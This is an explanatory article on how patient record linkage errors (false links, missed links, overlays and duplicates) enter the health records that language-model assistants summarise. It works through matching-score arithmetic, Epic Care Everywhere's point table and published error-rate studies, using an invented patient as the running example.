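# Patient record linkage errors in language-model assistants

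## How an assistant comes to hold one patient's records from several systems

Patient record linkage means deciding which records, in one or several computer systems, describe the same person. Hospital staff usually call it patient matching, and computer scientists call it entity resolution. Hospitals, laboratories and insurers have done it for decades, mostly so that doctors can see a patient's earlier tests and bills go to the right person. Since January 2026, it has also determined which records several popular chatbots read when people ask about their own health. These assistants run on language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a request. An assistant writes a single account of "the patient" from all the records it receives under one name. If those records were linked wrongly, the account can be fluent and agree with every record behind it but still be wrong about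 the person.

Linda Moore, an invented patient, was born on 4 March 1961. Her local hospital treats her for high blood pressure, and a commercial laboratory holds her blood tests. A heart clinic in the next state prescribes her a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, but still lists her under her former married name, Linda Hayes, at an old address. Software that gathers her records for an assistant adds the laboratory's tests to her hospital chart. It also adds the tests of another Linda Moore, born on 5 March 1961, because a one-digit difference in a birth date is usually a typing mistake. It leaves out the heart clinic's records because neither the surname nor the address matches.

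Linda needs a tooth out and asks for a summary to give the dentist. The assistant writes that she takes lisinopril for high blood pressure; that her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, rose from 5.4% in February to 8.4% in June, which is in the range for diabetes; and that her records list no blood thinner. Each statement matches the records the assistant received. But the February and June results come from two different women, and the dentist will plan the extraction without knowing that Linda bleeds easily.

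The stranger's tests came in through a **false link**, which joins two people's records as if they were one person's. The heart clinic's records were left out because of a **missed link**, which leaves one person's records unjoined, so that she appears as two people or only in part. Similar errors happen inside a single system. In an **overlay**, someone saves one person's data in another's chart, as when a hospital receptionist opens Linda's chart and registers the other Linda Moore's visit there. A **duplicate** is a second chart for the same person, which the hospital would create if it registered Linda once as Moore and once as Hayes. False links and overlays both produce a mixed chart, a set of records that reaches the assistant as one patient's but contains another person's data. An overlay is harder to see from outside than a false link, because the hospital filed the stranger's result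 under Linda's own name, birth date and chart number.

### Why there is no common number to go by

Linda's records are in three places because three organisations treated her and each keeps its own. *TEFCA and You* (2024), a patient leaflet from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes it as normal for one person's information to be spread across many record systems at hospitals and doctors' offices. Each system gives her a chart number that identifies her only in that system.

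Congress ordered a national patient number in the 1996 law that also gave the United States its medical privacy rules, but then grew worried that the number itself would threaten privacy. Since fiscal year 1999, the annual spending bills for HHS have carried a clause, now Section 510, that bars the department from spending federal money to adopt one. *Stakeholder Letter to House Appropriators on UPI Ban*, from CHIME, an association of hospital technology chiefs, asks Congress to drop the clause. The House of Representatives left the ban out of its bills for fiscal 2020 to 2023, according to Patient ID Now, a coalition that campaigns for repeal, but the final laws kept it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the coalition was again asking for the ban to be removed, from the fiscal 2027 bill.

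That leaves names, birth dates, addresses and telephone numbers, which are less reliable than they look. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, interviewed 37 officials, providers, vendors and others about matching. According to a summary of its report on ICD10monitor, a trade site for medical coders, they complained of missing and incorrect details and of systems that store the same hyphenated surname in different ways. Some suggested a national patient number, but many also said that no single measure would solve the problem.

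In England, the National Health Service gives each registered patient a ten-digit NHS number, which hospitals, family doctors and national databases all use. This removes much of the guesswork in matching records. But a patient who arrives unconscious cannot give the number, and an overseas visitor may not have one. Staff who lack the number look it up by name, birth date and postcode, and can pick the wrong person from the list. A wrong number does more damage than a misspelt name, because every system that relies on the number repeats the false link without comparing anything else.

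### Signing in to each portal

One way around matching is to let patients fetch their own records, which OpenAI's consumer health feature relies on. The company announced it to a small group of testers in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and began opening it to adults across the United States on 23 July (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). By November, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* said that logged-in US users on free and paid plans could connect Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical, the testing company Function Health and supported hospital portals. These include portals at hospitals that use Epic and Oracle Health, two of the largest makers of hospital record software, according to executives in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

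The user searches for a provider, and the provider's own sign-in page opens. After the user signs in and consents, the provider's server gives the app an access token, which the app uses to copy records from the chart linked to that portal account. The user repeats this for each provider. The user links the records by signing in to each portal, and no software compares names or birth dates between institutions.

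In Linda's case, this would have prevented both errors. The clinic's chart would have come in through its own login, whatever surname was on it, and the other woman's tests would have stayed in her own account. But a login cannot prevent an overlay. If the hospital has saved another patient's visit in Linda's chart, she will still see that visit when she logs in. A login also doesn't fix a duplicate, since the portal may show only one of her two charts.

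People can also make a false link by hand. A husband who signs in with his wife's password, or a mother with access to her child's portal, can easily attach the wrong person's chart. OpenAI and Google have rules against this but depend on users to follow them. OpenAI says the connected feature is for the user's own records, and Google's *Sync your medical records with the Fitbit app* forbids adding anyone else's, even a parent adding a child's.

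Missed links are the more common problem here, or at least the easier one to cause. Linda may forget to add the clinic, or the clinic may not be on the list. Connections also expire, and Google warns that some last only a day or a week before the user has to sign in again. Once a connection expires, the assistant keeps its old copy of the records but gets no new ones.

Records often pass through an intermediary between the portal and the chatbot. In January OpenAI named b.well, a company that connects apps to health records, as its partner for reaching US providers; it names no such partner in the July post or on the current help page. b.well uses a 13-step process to clean, reconcile, standardise and summarise records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. Reconciling is useful when two hospitals list the same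 drug under different names. But if the merged list no longer shows which hospital an entry came from, a patient who spots a drug she has never taken does not know which hospital to call.

OpenAI gives users a chance to spot the error. After connecting their records, users review their conditions, medications and family history, and can remove or add entries. These corrections change the profile in ChatGPT but not the provider's record. The review does not cover individual test results, so Linda could remove "diabetes" while the 8.4% result stayed among her synced records. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, such as a medication that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, but does not mention that an entry might belong to someone else.

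A wrong entry can affect ChatGPT's answers even when the user hasn't asked for a summary of their records. More than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health area, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on connected records in any chat, subject to the user's permission settings. If those records include another patient's allergy, it could influence which restaurant ChatGPT suggests.

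### Searching a network by identity

Several companies now let people gather their medical records without signing in to each provider's portal. The user proves who they are once, and an app sends out a demographic query, which is a request for records that identifies the patient by name, birth date, address and similar details instead of a login or a shared number. Institutions on the network look for a patient who fits and send back that patient's records. In the United States, much of this runs over TEFCA, a government-endorsed "network of networks" for exchanging health records. The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA for Individuals* lists the apps through which people can request their own records, including b.well and HealthEx, a startup that gathers records for Microsoft's and Anthropic's assistants.

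Microsoft's Copilot Health is the clearest example. *Copilot Health* announced a preview for US adults with a personal or family Microsoft 365 subscription. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* explains that HealthEx runs an automatic search based on an identity check and that users can also look up a provider by name.

Google renamed the Fitbit app Google Health in May 2026 (TechRepublic, *Google Rebrands Fitbit App as 'Google Health' in Major AI Wellness Push*, 2026). Users can either link a portal or have Google search for their records on their behalf after verifying their identity with the company CLEAR (Thng, *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, 2026). CLEAR asks for a telephone number, an email address, a selfie and a passport or driving licence.

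All of that establishes that the person holding the phone is Linda Moore, born on 4 March 1961, but not that a chart headed "Linda Moore" at a distant laboratory is hers. Matching software, usually at the institution or exchange that answers the query, decides that. It gives each candidate a match score (a number that sums how well the identifiers agree) and accepts those above a set level. The networks have rules about the identity details a request must carry, but even when the request is correct, the chart it is compared with may contain errors. Linda passes her identity check, but the laboratory returns another woman's tests and the heart clinic finds nobody called Moore. Both errors can happen during matching, and any overlay in a chart is returned with it.

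The missed link is also hard for the patient to recognise, because a clinic in the HealthEx network that fails to match her leaves the same gap on the screen as a clinic outside it. Microsoft explains that some providers' records are absent because HealthEx reaches more than 50,000 US provider organisations, but not all of them. That accounts only for clinics outside the network.

Google's search continues in the background and notifies the user when it finds a provider, but the user may still have to log in to that provider before any records sync. Where a login is required, a mistaken match should not bring in a stranger's chart from another hospital, because the user has to confirm the link.

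In January 2026, Anthropic opened health-record connections, in beta, to paying US users of its Claude assistant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reports that users verify their identity and connect their portal logins, after which HealthEx unifies the records. Claude then requests only the categories a question seems to need, such as medications or recent laboratory reports. This protects privacy, but it also gives the model less context in which another patient's result would look out of place. Anthropic's *HealthEx* directory page lists nine tools that Claude can call, including separate ones for medications, laboratory results and allergies. None of the tool names refers to how sure HealthEx is that a record belongs to the user.

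With the customer's consent, Amazon's Health AI obtains records through One Medical, which Amazon owns. Amazon calls the source a nationwide health information exchange, while Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* refers to state exchanges. Amazon does not explain how the exchange matches records to the customer.

Apps that rely on portal logins may also start using searches. In January b.well's chief executive, Kristen Valdes, told Fierce Healthcare that the company planned to add searches based on a CLEAR identity check to its portal logins. This change could expose an app's users to a new risk of false links, even if the app's name and most of its screens stayed the same.

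### Reading the chart inside a hospital

Assistants also gather patient records for doctors and nurses. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI let healthcare organisations connect Epic to ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for institutions (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, OpenAI, 2026). The launch partners included HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT collects the relevant notes, results and medications from the authorised record and cites them. Stanford Medicine built a similar tool, ChatEHR, for its own staff.

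In this case, the records were linked before anyone asked the assistant a question. A receptionist picked a chart when the patient arrived. The hospital's master patient index, a database of everyone it has treated and their chart numbers, linked charts from its different sites. Exchange software inside the record system may also have pulled in records from other hospitals by comparing names and birth dates. The assistant can therefore inherit all four kinds of error: an overlay or a duplicate from the front desk, and a false or missed link from the index or the exchange. Linda would know that she never had the June blood test, but someone else is reading the answer.

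The pointers back to the chart let a doctor check whether the assistant read the chart correctly, but not whether every record in it belongs to the patient. A doctor who follows the pointer from "HbA1c 8.4%" finds a genuine laboratory report with that result, filed under Linda's name, even if the blood was someone else's. OpenAI's test results have the same limit. Physicians gave 4,363 ratings to responses across 27 clinical uses, including medication review and handoff summaries, and judged 99.1% of the responses safe. Those ratings concern what ChatGPT did with the records it received, and OpenAI reports no trial in which some of the records belonged to another patient.

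## How matching software decides that two records belong to one person

Matching software usually compares only identifying details. The program that put the other Linda Moore's blood test into Linda's file compared names, birth dates, sex, and whatever addresses or telephone numbers the laboratory and the hospital had. It did not check whether one woman's blood sugar was likely to rise that much in four months.

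Matching software first cleans the details, then searches for a short list of records worth comparing, compares them field by field, turns the agreements into a match score and checks the score against a threshold. A service that keeps records from many places must then group the accepted pairs by person.

### Cleaning and blocking

Cleaning puts the same fact in the same form in every record. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for epidemiologists, lists the usual steps: put all names in one case, strip punctuation and stray spaces, remove titles and suffixes, ignore middle initials, write dates in a single format, and check for swapped days and months. *An open-source probabilistic record linkage process for records with family-level information* (Prindle, Suthar and Putnam-Hornstein, 2023) gives examples of placeholders, such as a Social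 Security number made up of zeros and the first name "Baby Boy". A program should blank these out, because otherwise unrelated newborns would match on them.

Some of this tidying removes information. If the software drops the suffix "Jnr", only the birth date distinguishes a father and son who share a name and address.

Comparing every record in one file with every record in another usually takes too much computation. Two files of 10,000 people each make 100 million pairs, and Sayers and colleagues show that splitting both files into ten equal regions and comparing only within a region cuts that to 10 million. This quick first search is called blocking. Some programs block on a strict rule, such as the same first letter of the surname, and others on a looser one, such as birth years no more than two apart.

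If the search fails to return a true pair, the software misses the link, however well the other details agree. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, give the example of Marie Curie, who might appear in another record as Salomea Skłodowska. No search on first name or surname would match those two records. In *Theory for Record Linkage*, the 1969 paper behind much of today's scoring, Fellegi and Sunter showed that blocking slightly lowers the rate of false links, because some records that look alike by chance are never compared, but raises the rate of missed links.

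Surname sound is a common choice for blocking. The standard Soundex code keeps a name's first letter and turns the consonants after it into up to three digits, so Moore, Muir and Mora all become M600. This handles misspellings but not surnames that change at marriage. Hayes becomes H200, so a search for Linda Moore at the heart clinic does not retrieve Linda Hayes, and her birth date is never compared. Keeping both names may not help, because software that codes Moore-Hayes as one word produces M620, which matches neither code. Running several searches, such as one on surname sound and another on telephone number, recovers many of these pairs but requires more comparisons.

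### Fixed rules and weighted evidence

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as linking two records if first name, surname and birth date agree exactly. Anyone can check such a rule by eye, but it misses a match if a name has a hyphen in only one of the records. In a small example from Sayers and colleagues, two files list the same four people, and a rule requiring identical first and last names links only one of the four.

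Programs can soften the rule by measuring how similar two entries are. One measure counts the single-character changes that turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 1. "Steel" and "Steele" differ by one change in six characters, so they score 0.83. "Ben-Shlomo" with and without its hyphen scores 0.9, so a one-character error lowers the score more for short names. Sound codes are also biased, because their designers had anglicised names in mind.

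Even a softened rule has no good way to say that a shared birth date is stronger evidence than a shared sex. Probabilistic scoring does this by giving every field two numbers. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. Typing errors, house moves and marriages keep *m* below 1, so it reflects the quality of the data. The other, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to two different people, which makes it a measure of coincidence. Fellegi and Sunter turn the pair into a weight:

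weight if the field agrees = log₂(*m* / *u*)

weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

Disagreement normally gives a negative weight, and a field that is blank on either side counts as zero. The program adds the weights of all the fields. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person:

posterior odds = prior odds × 2^(total weight)

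The prior odds are the odds that two records belong to one person before the software compares any names or dates, and the posterior odds are the odds after that comparison.

Suppose a hospital searches a pool of a million records for one woman and finds a record that agrees with hers on first name, surname, birth date and sex. Round values for *m* and *u* give these weights:

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m* / *u* | Weight |
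|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.6 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 1/30,000 | 29,400 | 14.8 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.0 |
| All four agree | | | about 498 million | 28.9 |

Thirty thousand is roughly the number of days in 82 years. The figure of 0.01 for a name is the right order of magnitude. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* uses US name frequencies and gives a 1.24% chance that two random people's surnames share a sound code, and a 0.5% chance that their first names do. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink from analysts at the UK Ministry of Justice, suggests about 0.005 for a surname.

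If the woman certainly has one record in the pool, the prior odds that any given record is hers are one to a million, and the posterior odds are 498 million divided by a million, or about 500 to 1. Counting expected matches gives the same answer, because her own record agrees on all four fields with probability 0.83, while the expected number of strangers' records that do so by chance is only 0.0017.

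Often she may have no record there. Ross, Sanz and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of an Electronic Health Record Patient Linkage Module*, studied two neighbouring health systems in Los Angeles, where the software found a record at UCLA Health for 12.6% of the patients seen at Cedars-Sinai. If 12.6% is the chance that she has a record in the pool, the odds of a correct link fall to about 63 to 1. The identifiers agree as well as before, but the risk of a false link is eight times higher because fewer of the people searched for have a record there.

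If the surnames disagree, as they do for Linda Hayes, the pair loses the 6.6 points for agreement and another 4.3 as a penalty, which leaves 18.0. Even if Linda is certain to have a record in the pool, the odds that this one is hers are about 1 to 4, so a record with the same first name, birth date and sex is more likely to belong to a stranger. A matching telephone number or email address would settle the matter, provided the clinic's number for her is still current.

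A score that leaves out the prior can greatly overstate the chance that two records match. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, the documentation for a commercial matching product, says that the product converts the summed weights to a number between 0 and 1 without any prior odds, and warns users to treat the result as a ranking, not a measured probability. The same formula gives the Linda Hayes pair 0.999996, but the actual chance that the two records belong to one person, in the pool of a million, is about one in five.

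Fellegi and Sunter show that agreement on a name is worth more the rarer the name is. In the table above, agreement on a surname that one person in 10,000 has would earn 13.2 points instead of 6.6. Two records for a Linda Moore are therefore weaker evidence that they belong to one person than two records that share an unusual name, but a program that uses one *u* for all surnames scores both pairs the same.

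An analyst can estimate *m* and *u* from pairs whose identity a shared number has already established, or let the program infer them from the files, though Fellegi and Sunter warn that inferring them well takes a lot of data. Using a single *m* for everyone is a simplification. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* found that error rates in English hospital data vary with patients' characteristics, and that weights which allow for this reduced the resulting bias in a simulation. A group whose names clerks often misspell needs a lower *m* for names, so that a misspelling counts less heavily against a true link.

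### Where to put the threshold

Fellegi and Sunter set two score thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and pairs in between are "possible links" for a person to decide. They proved that, for any two error rates the user will accept, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest pairs undecided. They assumed that *m* and *u* are known and left the choice of error rates to the user. Sayers and colleagues concede that setting the thresholds can take trial and error.

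Reviewing the middle band by hand suits a research team with months to spare. A hospital that looks for outside records the night before an appointment generally has nobody to review the doubtful cases, so it uses a single threshold. *Patient Matching*, the documentation of Zus, a company that gathers records for other firms, describes a compromise in which staff routinely review matches that score just above the company's thresholds. This can catch false links, but not links missed because they scored just below a threshold.

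The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many patients a matcher links. In *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial matcher on 849,157 patients from the same two Los Angeles systems. The matcher, which had learned its scoring from examples, linked 9% of the patients at its strictest cut-off, 27% at the middle one and 29% at the loosest, with nothing else changed. Trained models of this kind, and more recently language models, can replace the sum of weights, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

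### The published points in Epic's Care Everywhere

Ross and colleagues published the scoring table for Epic's Care Everywhere. The evening before a scheduled visit, this module searches other hospitals' Epic systems for the same patient. It first retrieves candidates whose surname has the same sound code. It then adds up each candidate's points and makes a link if exactly one candidate scores more than 20. The points below are the default settings that both Los Angeles systems used from November 2016 to April 2017. The last two columns apply them to a pair of same-sex twins who share contact details but not a first name, and to a woman who has changed only her surname.

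| What agrees | Points | Twins | Changed surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name (with or without middle initial) | 10 | – | – |
| Last name sounds alike | 5 | 5 | – |
| Exact sex | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact birth date | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Birth date with one digit different | 6 | – | – |
| Birth date: month and day, or year | 1 | – | – |
| Exact phone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact email address | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact address | 2 | 2 | 2 |
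| Similar address | 1 | – | – |
| Exact city | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact ZIP code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **16** |

The twins' records score high enough to match, but the woman's would not. The table has no negative scores, so the twins miss the ten points for a matching first name but lose nothing for having different ones. The software may never score the woman's records at all, because a search on the sound of "Moore" does not return "Hayes". Surname changes were the most common fault in the missed links that Ross and colleagues examined, at 44%. They found those links by searching instead on email address, on telephone number, and on birth date combined with first name and ZIP code.

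If the other hospital has a chart only for the twin sister, her chart is the only candidate above 20 and the module links to the wrong child. If it has treated both twins, the child's own chart scores at least 26 and her sister's scores 21. Both are above 20, so under the published rule the module links to neither.

The table doesn't specify whether an exact full name earns 10 points or 10 plus the 5 for sounding alike. With 10 points, the two Linda Moores, born a day apart, score 17 and stay separate, but with 15 they score 22 and are merged into one patient. If an exact name earns only 10, raising the threshold enough to keep twins apart would also separate the records of a woman whose name, birth date, sex and telephone agree, but who has moved to another town and has no email on file, because both pairs of records score 21.

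A false link would also last longer than a missed one. Care Everywhere searched again at later visits for patients it had not linked, but it never rechecked existing links.

All of this is calculated from a published table, not from a test of Epic's current product. Hospitals can change the weights, and Epic may have changed the defaults. Bell and colleagues report that the two Los Angeles systems still used the default settings for searches between January 2021 and June 2023. Measured false links there were very rare, and the causes they describe are the expected ones, twins and people with similar common names who shared a birth date.

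The 2020 paper classes the module as probabilistic, while the 2026 paper describes it as "rule-based deterministic matching". Both descriptions are partly right. The module adds up weighted evidence, as Fellegi and Sunter do, but its points are fixed numbers rather than estimates from the hospital's own data. The points table gives no extra credit for a rare surname and does not adjust for the size of the pool, so the module treats a score of 21 the same way in a town clinic and in a system with five million charts.

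### Why relatives defeat the arithmetic

Adding weights is only sound if the fields are independent. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, when two records belong to different people, an accidental agreement on name must not make an accidental agreement on address any more likely. The parts of an address break this rule in a small way. Sayers and colleagues point out that two records with the same postal code will probably agree on street and county too, so counting all three counts one fact several times. The Care Everywhere table has a little of this double counting, because address, city and ZIP code each get separate points.

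The formula fails badly for families. Campbell and Young (2024), in *Identifying a Birth Cohort of Twins from Linked Data*, note that twins share a surname, a birth date and a home, and that administrative databases often attribute both twins' events to one person. For same-sex twins in the pool of a million, the first names disagree and the other three fields agree, so the odds that the two records belong to one child are about 0.56 to 1, which is appropriately uncertain. If the software also compares addresses, and these agree in 70% of pairs from one person and in one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the twins' shared address multiplies the odds by 7,000, to 3,900 to 1 in favour of a single child.

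The multiplication is wrong because the relevant alternative is that the second record belongs to a twin sister, and sisters who are children nearly always share an address. If both girls have records in the pool, surname, birth date, sex and address agree whichever girl the second record belongs to. Only the first name helps tell them apart. It differs in one in ten pairs of records from the same child and in practically all pairs from the two sisters, so when it differs, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the second record is the sister's.

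Children's records are harder to match because they can contain their parents' contact details. Zus mentions this problem and lists family members as a common pattern among its wrong matches, particularly twins and newborns with names like "Baby Boy A" and "Baby Boy B". Zus also gives extra weight to records that arrive over a network because it expects the sending facility to have done its own matching. This is usually reasonable, but it means the two checks are not independent, and if the facility matched a record wrongly, the extra weight makes Zus more likely to accept the error.

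Researchers disagree about how much departures from the independence assumption matter. Fellegi and Sunter believed the method was "quite robust" to them as long as the files held enough identifying information, and Sayers and colleagues cite a textbook that calls the weights quite accurate in spite of them. Binette and Steorts (2022) are more cautious in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of the field, and write that the simplifying assumptions usually do not hold. These views can be reconciled because most pairs of records in a large file belong to unrelated people, for whom independence is a fair approximation. The average error rate can therefore be low even though twins, or a father and son with the same name, run a much higher risk of error.

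One remedy is to change the statistical model. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) looked for fields in a county health department's patient registry that agreed together more often than expected. Adding terms for those combinations gave a model that fitted the data better. The other remedy is to add a rule for the dangerous case of multiple births. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of English hospital admissions, accepted pairs with a total weight above 22.8 if neither the NHS number nor the local hospital number disagreed. If the NHS numbers differed, which can happen because the numbers can be wrong, the pair needed a weight above 35 and no sign of a multiple birth. The multiple-birth check works only where someone has recorded the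 multiple birth, and a demographic query doesn't give the receiving hospital that information.

### From pairs to persons

A score determines whether one pair of records matches, but a hospital group's patient index, or a company that gathers records from dozens of places, must also group all the records by person. The matches must at least be consistent. As Binette and Steorts put it, if record *a* links to *b* and *b* links to *c*, then *a* must also link to *c*. The usual method enforces this through transitive closure, which assigns all records connected by a chain of accepted links to one person.

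Chaining is quick, but a single bad pair can do a lot of harm. Suppose each of the two Linda Moores has six records in an index. A clerk then enters a new visit with one woman's birth date and the other's telephone number, and that record scores above the threshold against one record in each group. Chaining combines all thirteen records into one patient. This links 36 pairs of original records that belong to different women, although the software may have scored many of those pairs low or never compared them. Lauren and colleagues add that the risk of such merges grows with the size of the population.

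Their October 2026 paper compares eleven ways of grouping the scored pairs, including chaining. Five were already established in record linkage, and six came from neighbouring fields, mostly the study of social and other networks. They tested all eleven on three simulated data sets and on 6.9 million laboratory records from South Africa's national HIV cohort. Three of the borrowed methods, Leiden, Louvain and label propagation, were among the most accurate throughout.

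Leiden, Louvain and label propagation all take into account the links around a given link. Leiden and Louvain start with each record in its own group and move records between groups as long as this makes the groups denser inside and more sparsely connected to each other. Label propagation gives every record its own label, and each record then repeatedly adopts the label most common among its neighbours. These methods tend to cut a lone link between two tight clusters, such as the one between the two Lindas, and to keep a link with a middling score inside a tight cluster, which a fixed threshold would have discarded.

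The table compares chaining with whichever version of Leiden did best on each data set. "Wrongly joined" is the share of records that a method placed with another person's records, and "missed" is the share it failed to place with the same person's other records. Both are measured from one randomly chosen record in each group.

| Data | Wrongly joined: chaining | Wrongly joined: Leiden | Missed: chaining | Missed: Leiden | Missed even with perfect grouping |
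|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 5,000 records | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Simulated, 50,000 records | 5.7% | 4.8% | 18.5% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Simulated, 7 million records | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| South African HIV cohort, 6.9 million records | 4.9% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Lauren and colleagues report cutting linkage error by up to 66%. That figure comes from the 50,000-record set and is a share of the error that grouping could remove, which excludes true pairs already lost in blocking. The cut was 37% for the HIV cohort. The last column shows the links lost to blocking. In the two largest sets, these made up more than half of the missed links that remained after Leiden grouping.

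Most of the gain came from fewer missed links. The share of wrongly joined records fell by less than one percentage point in every set, so better grouping helps patients whose history is split across several records more than those whose chart contains someone else's results. The comparison also favours methods that need tuning, since the reported settings are the ones that did best on data with known answers. In the HIV cohort, only about 15% of records have a national identity number to check against. However, on a second set of 6.9 million records not used for tuning, the combined accuracy score changed by no more than 0.1%.

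Leiden, Louvain and label propagation all involve random choices, so two runs on identical data can group the records differently. Across five runs on the HIV cohort, 0.7% of groups (13,878) from the best Leiden version changed at least once, compared with 4.7% from label propagation. Lauren and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. This makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't make the groups more likely to be correct.

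They also adapted the methods to identity data by dropping very weak links before grouping and then rejoining any groups connected by a very strong link. Rejoining protects a person who has only two records with one excellent match between them. But if the records of twins score 0.995 and the cut-off for rejoining is 0.99, as it was for the HIV cohort, the program rejoins the two children's records after the grouping step has separated them.

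## How often links are wrong or missing, and what happens to the patients

Researchers who check conventional matching software against a more reliable reference usually find more missed links than false ones. Their error rates are hard to compare because one team may divide its errors by all the patients it searched for, and another by only those who had a record to find.

### One set of missed links, two percentages

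During the six-month Los Angeles study of Care Everywhere, Cedars-Sinai asked UCLA Health about 181,567 different patients. The software linked 22,923 to a UCLA record and reported no match for the other 158,644. Ross and colleagues looked for mistakes in both groups.

To find false links, the team pulled out the 256 linked pairs that differed in any way on first name, birth date or the last four digits of the Social Security number. Typing errors and similar mistakes explained 247 of them, and matching addresses, telephone numbers or emails confirmed another six. The team read the medical records for the last three and decided that each pair probably belonged to one person. One of the three remained doubtful because the name was common and the two Social Security numbers were completely different. The team found no false links among 22,923, but by the usual statistical rule for zero counts,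 the true rate could still be as high as about one in 7,600, assuming the screen missed no false links.

The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives the positive predictive value, the share of links that were correct, as 97.1%, which would mean that about 3% of links were false. In the results table, this value is 100%, and 97.0% is the share of non-links that were correct.

To estimate missed links, the team searched for the unlinked patients again without relying on the surname, which gave 7,613 strong candidates. They checked 623 by hand, confirmed 383, and projected that Care Everywhere had missed 4,712 patients in all. There are two ways to turn that number into a rate:

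missed share of non-links = 4,712 / 158,644 = 2.97%

missed share of patients with a UCLA record = 4,712 / (22,923 + 4,712) = 17.1%

The 2.97% is the chance that an answer of "no match" is wrong. The 17.1% is the chance that the software misses a record that exists, which makes its sensitivity 82.9%. The first figure is small because most Cedars-Sinai patients had never been to UCLA, so they had no record there to miss.

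The 3% would therefore change with a different neighbour, even if the software worked just as well. If half of Cedars-Sinai's patients had UCLA records and the software still missed 17.1% of them, about 15% of the non-links would be wrong. If only one patient in a hundred had a UCLA record, about 0.2% would be wrong. Linda Moore knows she has been to the heart clinic, so the 17% applies to her.

Even 17% is probably too low, because the second search counted only pairs that scored above 20 on Care Everywhere's point system, and a woman whose surname has changed completely should score at most 16. It is unclear from the paper why some of these women were counted anyway, and others may have been missed. A looser search would not easily fix this, because reviewers confirmed only 26 of the 100 candidates they checked among those found by telephone number alone.

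### Results from England, South Africa and Indiana

Hospital records in England are still linked wrongly even though patients have a national number, the NHS number. In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) tested the rules that connected one patient's admissions in the national hospital statistics. To be linked, two records had to agree on sex and birth date, and also share an NHS number, a hospital number and postcode, or just a postcode if the NHS numbers did not conflict. They ran the rules on records from 33 children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales, where dedicated staff check the details and a national audit gives each child a unique number.

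The data covered 166,406 admissions between 2004 and 2014. The rules should have linked 88,596 of these to another admission of the same child, but they missed 3,609, or 4.1%. They made 176 false links among the other 77,810, or 0.2%. Because a missed link makes a returning child look like a new one, the calculated readmission rate was 3.8% too low. The team expects more errors in the hospital statistics, where the details are less reliable than in the audit.

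Most of the false links (131) involved a missing NHS number. Another 38 joined records that carried the same NHS number but belonged to different children. The team also varied how strictly the rules checked postcodes. Ignoring spaces cut missed links from 4.1% to 3.8% but raised false links from 0.2% to 3.4%. On these totals, this looser rule would recover about 270 true links and add about 2,500 false ones.

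The audit also relied on matching to get its number, though staff reviewed the doubtful pairs. Fingerprints provide a more independent check. *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services* used 623 fingerprint-confirmed pairs from a population survey and a clinic in rural South Africa. The best automatic method tested found 83.6% of the pairs, close to the Los Angeles figure, and 95.1% of its links were correct. When staff reviewed 10% of the pairs, the share of correct links rose to 96.9%. Adding the first name of another household member also helped.

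In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran a Fellegi-Sunter matcher on four Indiana databases: a statewide health information exchange, newborn screening records, the federal register of deaths and a county health department's registry. They linked records within each of the first two and compared the other two with the exchange. Two reviewers judged each of 62,000 sampled pairs and agreed on 96.1%, and a third settled the rest. The results were much worse than in the English study, especially for newborns and the register of deaths.

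| Study | False links, as a share of links made | Missed links, as a share of true links | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, two Los Angeles systems | None confirmed in 22,923 | 17.1% (projected) | Hand review of suspicious pairs and a sample |
| Hagger-Johnson and colleagues, children's intensive care | 0.2% | 4.1% | The audit's own patient number |
| *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, rural South Africa | 4.9% | 16.4% | Fingerprints |
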